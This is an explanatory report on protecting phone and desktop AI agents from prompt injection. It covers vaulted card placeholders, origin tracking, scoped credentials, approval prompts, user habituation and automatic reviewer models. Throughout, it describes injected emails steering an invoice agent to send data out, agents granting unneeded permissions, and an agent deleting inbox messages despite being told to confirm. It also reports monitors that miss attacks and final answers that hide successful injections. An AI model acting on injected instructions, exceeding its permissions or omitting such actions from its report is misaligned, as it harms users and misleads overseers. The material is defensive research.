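AOHP hides private values from the model. If a page shows the user's card number, the agent receives a placeholder with a random identifier and a label identifying the value as a payment card. The real number stays in a vault that the operating system controls. To pay for something, the agent asks a trusted component to use the placeholder. This component checks the purpose and destination, asks the user if necessary, and enters the number directly in the payment form. The system also marks anything derived from the number so it can check again before that data leaves the phone.

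If a stranger's email asked for the card number, the agent could reply only with the placeholder, which is useless to the stranger. An injection could still make the agent request a payment to the wrong person, in which case AOHP relies on its policy and the user's approval to block the payment.

Zhao and colleagues tested AOHP's protections on a payment app they built for the purpose, with its sensitive fields already marked. AOHP passed all five checks, which included hiding account details, requiring consent for payments and refusing requests that its policy didn't cover. The researchers give no attack success rate. An ordinary app without marked fields would depend on detection rules, which might miss some sensitive fields.

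In a separate test of 30 tasks, OpenClaw's average completion rate, with credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 54.44 percent on standard Android to 75.56 percent on AOHP. AOHP also gives agents simpler descriptions of the screen, direct commands and better access to notifications, so the security checks could still lower the completion rate. Testing AOHP with and without the checks would measure their effect.

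### What Android knows about the source of text

These checks depend on knowing where information came from. When an agent reads the screen, Android can often identify the source only in part.

Ahn and Lee displayed a web page inside an Android app. The page embedded a document from a different web address, as a page with an advertisement might. The browser component recorded the two origins separately, but the accessibility data identified only the app and neither document's origin, so an agent reading it couldn't tell which words came from the embedded document. The result was the same on an unmodified version of Android. They tested only a simple page and two versions of the browser component, so other configurations may expose more information.

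A mail app presents a similar difficulty. Android records the mail app as the source of both a supplier's invoice and a stranger's instructions, so a check that relies on this record must either allow both or block both.

Ahn and Lee tested how well a monitor could protect an agent using only app names. They modified Android to record which apps the agent had read in the past 60 seconds. If the list included an untrusted app, the monitor blocked any action with an outside effect unless the user had confirmed it. They ran the test with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini, and no user confirmation. The models chose the attacker's target in all 19 attack trials, and the monitor blocked every message. It also blocked all 20 harmless messages that the agents tried to send after reading an untrusted app. Because apps stayed on the list for a minute, they could also affect the next task,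 even though that task involved no untrusted content.

Ahn and Lee also built a modified browser that passes each document's origin to Android. A second check could then permit content from one embedded document and refuse it from another. In 24 trials, a live agent selected no disallowed content. The prototype doesn't yet verify that the origin information comes from the browser, or record the content and its origin in one step, so an attacker might be able to forge the origin or swap the content. It also covers only web pages. For the check to distinguish between two emails, the mail app would have to provide each sender's identity in the same way.

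### Agents that need real accounts

One objection to sandboxes is that a useful agent needs the accounts they withhold. An agent can't help much with email, for example, unless it can open the mailbox, and once it can, the sandbox no longer protects the mail.

Singh and Srinivasa's results support the objection, since their sandbox blocked every harmless task that required sending something. But an account usually combines many permissions, and a task rarely needs all of them. Goel suggests replacing an agent's company-wide login with access tokens limited to the user's own permissions, although these tokens take work to manage and can complicate a task when the limits are narrow. Those permissions may still be far more than the task needs. A program outside the sandbox can limit the agent further by keeping the password and performing only certain operations for the agent, much as AOHP's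 vault lets an agent pay with a card without receiving its number.

If such a program lets the invoice agent only read unread mail and save attachments to one folder, the stranger's message can't make the agent send an invoice anywhere, and the agent can still do everything the user asked. The agent could save a forged invoice, so a person or another program has to check each invoice before paying it.

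An agent that answers suppliers' emails is harder to protect, because it needs to send mail and the contents depend on what outsiders write. A rule could limit replies to the address that sent the question, which would prevent the agent from forwarding an invoice to a new address. But a stranger could still ask for last month's invoice and receive it in the reply.

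## Asking the user to approve

When a supplier emails to ask for a copy of last month's invoice, a rule written in advance can't easily settle whether the agent should send it. The user often can, so many agents stop and ask. The argument for this defence has four premises:

1. The prompt shows the action that the software will really carry out.
2. The user understands what that action will do.
3. The user pays attention to the prompt.
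4. Prompts are rare enough that the agent is still useful.

The first three must all hold for the same request. If each held for 80 percent of dangerous requests, independently of the others, the user could stop only about half of those requests.

### Forms of approval

**Consent at installation** happens once, as when a user switches on an accessibility service. It interrupts the user least, but the user decides before anyone knows what the agent will do. It can also be hard to withdraw. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found no way within Claude Cowork to revoke a session's access to a folder.

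**Approval per action** stops the agent before each step, much as macOS 27.3 can ask each time an agent needs access.

**Requiring approval only for risky actions** lets agents take routine steps without asking. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, agents can freely edit files in the user's workflow and data folders. They need approval to write elsewhere in the home folder, because otherwise they could change their own permission settings. Submitting a workflow always needs approval, even if the user has turned off prompts for ordinary commands.

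**A model that approves in the user's place** reviews each request and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user.

Software outside the agent's model has to enforce any approval requirement. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. A product's approval setting can also fail to work as labeled. Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, which still created an email draft without asking them.

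### What the prompt shows

Approval prompts in current products mostly show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The effect of even a short command can be unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports and found uninformative prompts in 31.

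A prompt that gives only a click's coordinates is worse still, and the time spent reading it can widen the window for action rebinding.

Sometimes the agent answers a prompt meant for the user, as when agents accepted other apps' confirmation dialogs during action rebinding. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested this without an attacker. Four models carried out 67 tasks on Android, and a permission request popped up partway through each one, such as microphone access for the clock. The models granted between 25.6 percent (GPT-5) and 69.2 percent (Gemini 3 Flash) of the requests that the task didn't need. A stricter instruction cut this to 1.5 percent or less for every model, but GPT-5 then granted only 16.2 percent of the legitimate requests, down from 67.6 percent.

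### Two prompts for the same invoice

Suppose the stranger's email has led the invoice agent to request a command that sends last month's invoice to an outside address. The user has already approved a dozen commands that listed folders and saved attachments. The next prompt reads:

> Run command?

The approval request looks like all the others, so the user assumes it is another step in the filing and allows it, and the invoice leaves the laptop.

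Now suppose the prompt reads:

> Send last month's invoice to billing@example.com? You have never written to this address. The request comes from an email by an unknown sender.

The user asked for filing, not sending, and can see the mismatch without knowing any shell commands.

The second prompt is much harder to produce. Software may not be able to identify the file and the recipient in a script, and a screenshot doesn't show who made the request. The agent's model can't be trusted to write the prompt either, because the stranger's email might cause it to describe the address as the user's accountant's.

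### Attention and habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. *Safety Nudges* (2026) notes that people who see repeated security warnings pay less and less attention to them and follow them less often. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reports that in most quantitative studies, users dismissed security notices more often than the researchers wanted, though some researchers blamed misunderstanding instead of habituation. Changing a warning's appearance can help, according to a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues listed in *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026).

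Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent by August 2026. A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. Users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they examine plans more closely, but they may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently.

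In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

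Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make automatic review the default. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. But the decline during the session fits habituation, and even the early rate was low, so fewer prompts alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners who use agents at work about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One person they interviewed had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what the person expected.

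Knowing about the risks may not make users much more careful about approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61 percent did so. The figure was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43 percent among the rest. This difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it. Developers who inspected the exact changes to files were more careful with several types of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

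### The cost of asking often

Some users turn off approval prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Prompting for every action can therefore protect users less than a few well-chosen prompts would.

Yan tested two ways of asking users for approval less often. In the study, 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending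 or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so every failure in that group was the user's decision. Yan recruited some of the rules group later than the other participants, which makes comparisons with that group less reliable.

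These prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, yet people who saw every prompt still approved two in five of the actions they hadn't requested. Some of those actions looked helpful. For example, 88 percent of these people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The unrequested actions originated with the agent, so the study doesn't show whether people would refuse more often if a prompt identified a stranger as the source.

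The group that approved everything spent about eight seconds on each action. At that pace, 200 prompts would take 26 minutes. Adding detail to help users understand a prompt makes it take longer to read, so it becomes more important to ask rarely.

### A model that approves for the user

Claude Code's auto mode skips review for actions it considers safe, such as reading files or editing project files. A separate model checks the rest in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and the model then reasons about the flagged actions before it blocks or allows them. After the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

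The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. In the invoice example, it would receive a request to file invoices and a command that sends one to an outside address. It could detect the conflict without reading the stranger's email, so the email's text couldn't influence it to approve the command. But if the user had asked the agent to reply to suppliers, the reviewer couldn't check what they had requested.

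In Anthropic's first published tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's history.

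Anthropic later commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and Codex. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average without any permission checks, so the models' own resistance explains most of this result. Automatic review helped GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex more, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. Trajectory Labs did not adapt the attacks to auto mode.

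In July 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that attackers could get past automatic approval in Claude Code and Codex, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The published tests mainly cover coding agents, so they are weaker evidence of how well a reviewer judges clicks on a desktop.

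### Attacks missing from the final answer

A user who doesn't approve each action may rely on the agent's closing report to find out what it did. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, August 2026) measured how often that report leaves out a successful injection. The study ran 949 combinations of user task and attacker task from AgentDojo on four models, using agents that called tools rather than operating a screen.

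The covert success rate is the share of all runs in which the attacker's task succeeded and the final answer did not reveal it. GPT-4o judged whether an answer revealed the attack, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels. The table shows the results without defences for an attack they designed to stay hidden.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Succeeded with no trace in the answer |
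|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 17.9% |

An agent's final answer tends to describe what the agent did last, so if the agent carries out the attacker's task and then returns to the user's, the answer often mentions only the user's task.

Defences reduced successful attacks more reliably than they exposed the remaining ones. Task Shield, an action monitor, cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen to 11.2 percent, but nearly all the attacks that still succeeded were covert. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow fewer injected instructions. The study also covers only single requests, and in a longer conversation the user might notice the attack later.

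A log kept by software outside the model would be a better record than the agent's own account. Only 20 percent of the developers Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited agent actions.

### When to ask

User approval can stop an irreversible action before it happens, whereas a log only helps afterwards. It draws on things the user knows and the software doesn't, such as whether a supplier is owed a copy of an invoice. It also assigns responsibility by recording that a particular person agreed to a particular payment.

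One objection to approval prompts is that they leave the decision to the person least able to judge it. The developer knows how the agent works, and the operating system can determine which files a command opens, but the user may have only one line of text and a few seconds to decide. If that line is "run command", the user's click doesn't prove that they agreed to send an invoice to a stranger. The company that wrote the prompt could then blame the user for an attack that the prompt hid.

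The strength of this objection depends on the action. In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve every action refused 65 percent of requests to permanently delete an old timesheet, 68 percent of those for lounge passes and 79 percent of those to post publicly about their travels. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits with people judging consequences better than commands. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 percent said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain privileges.

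The evidence supports asking the user to approve actions that are rare, hard to undo and easy to describe, such as paying, sending a file to a new recipient, deleting something without a backup, or granting the agent more access. An agent working overnight would have to hold these actions until the user could approve them in the morning. For routine commands and clicks, the evidence supports using a sandbox, narrower permissions or automatic review instead of another prompt. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
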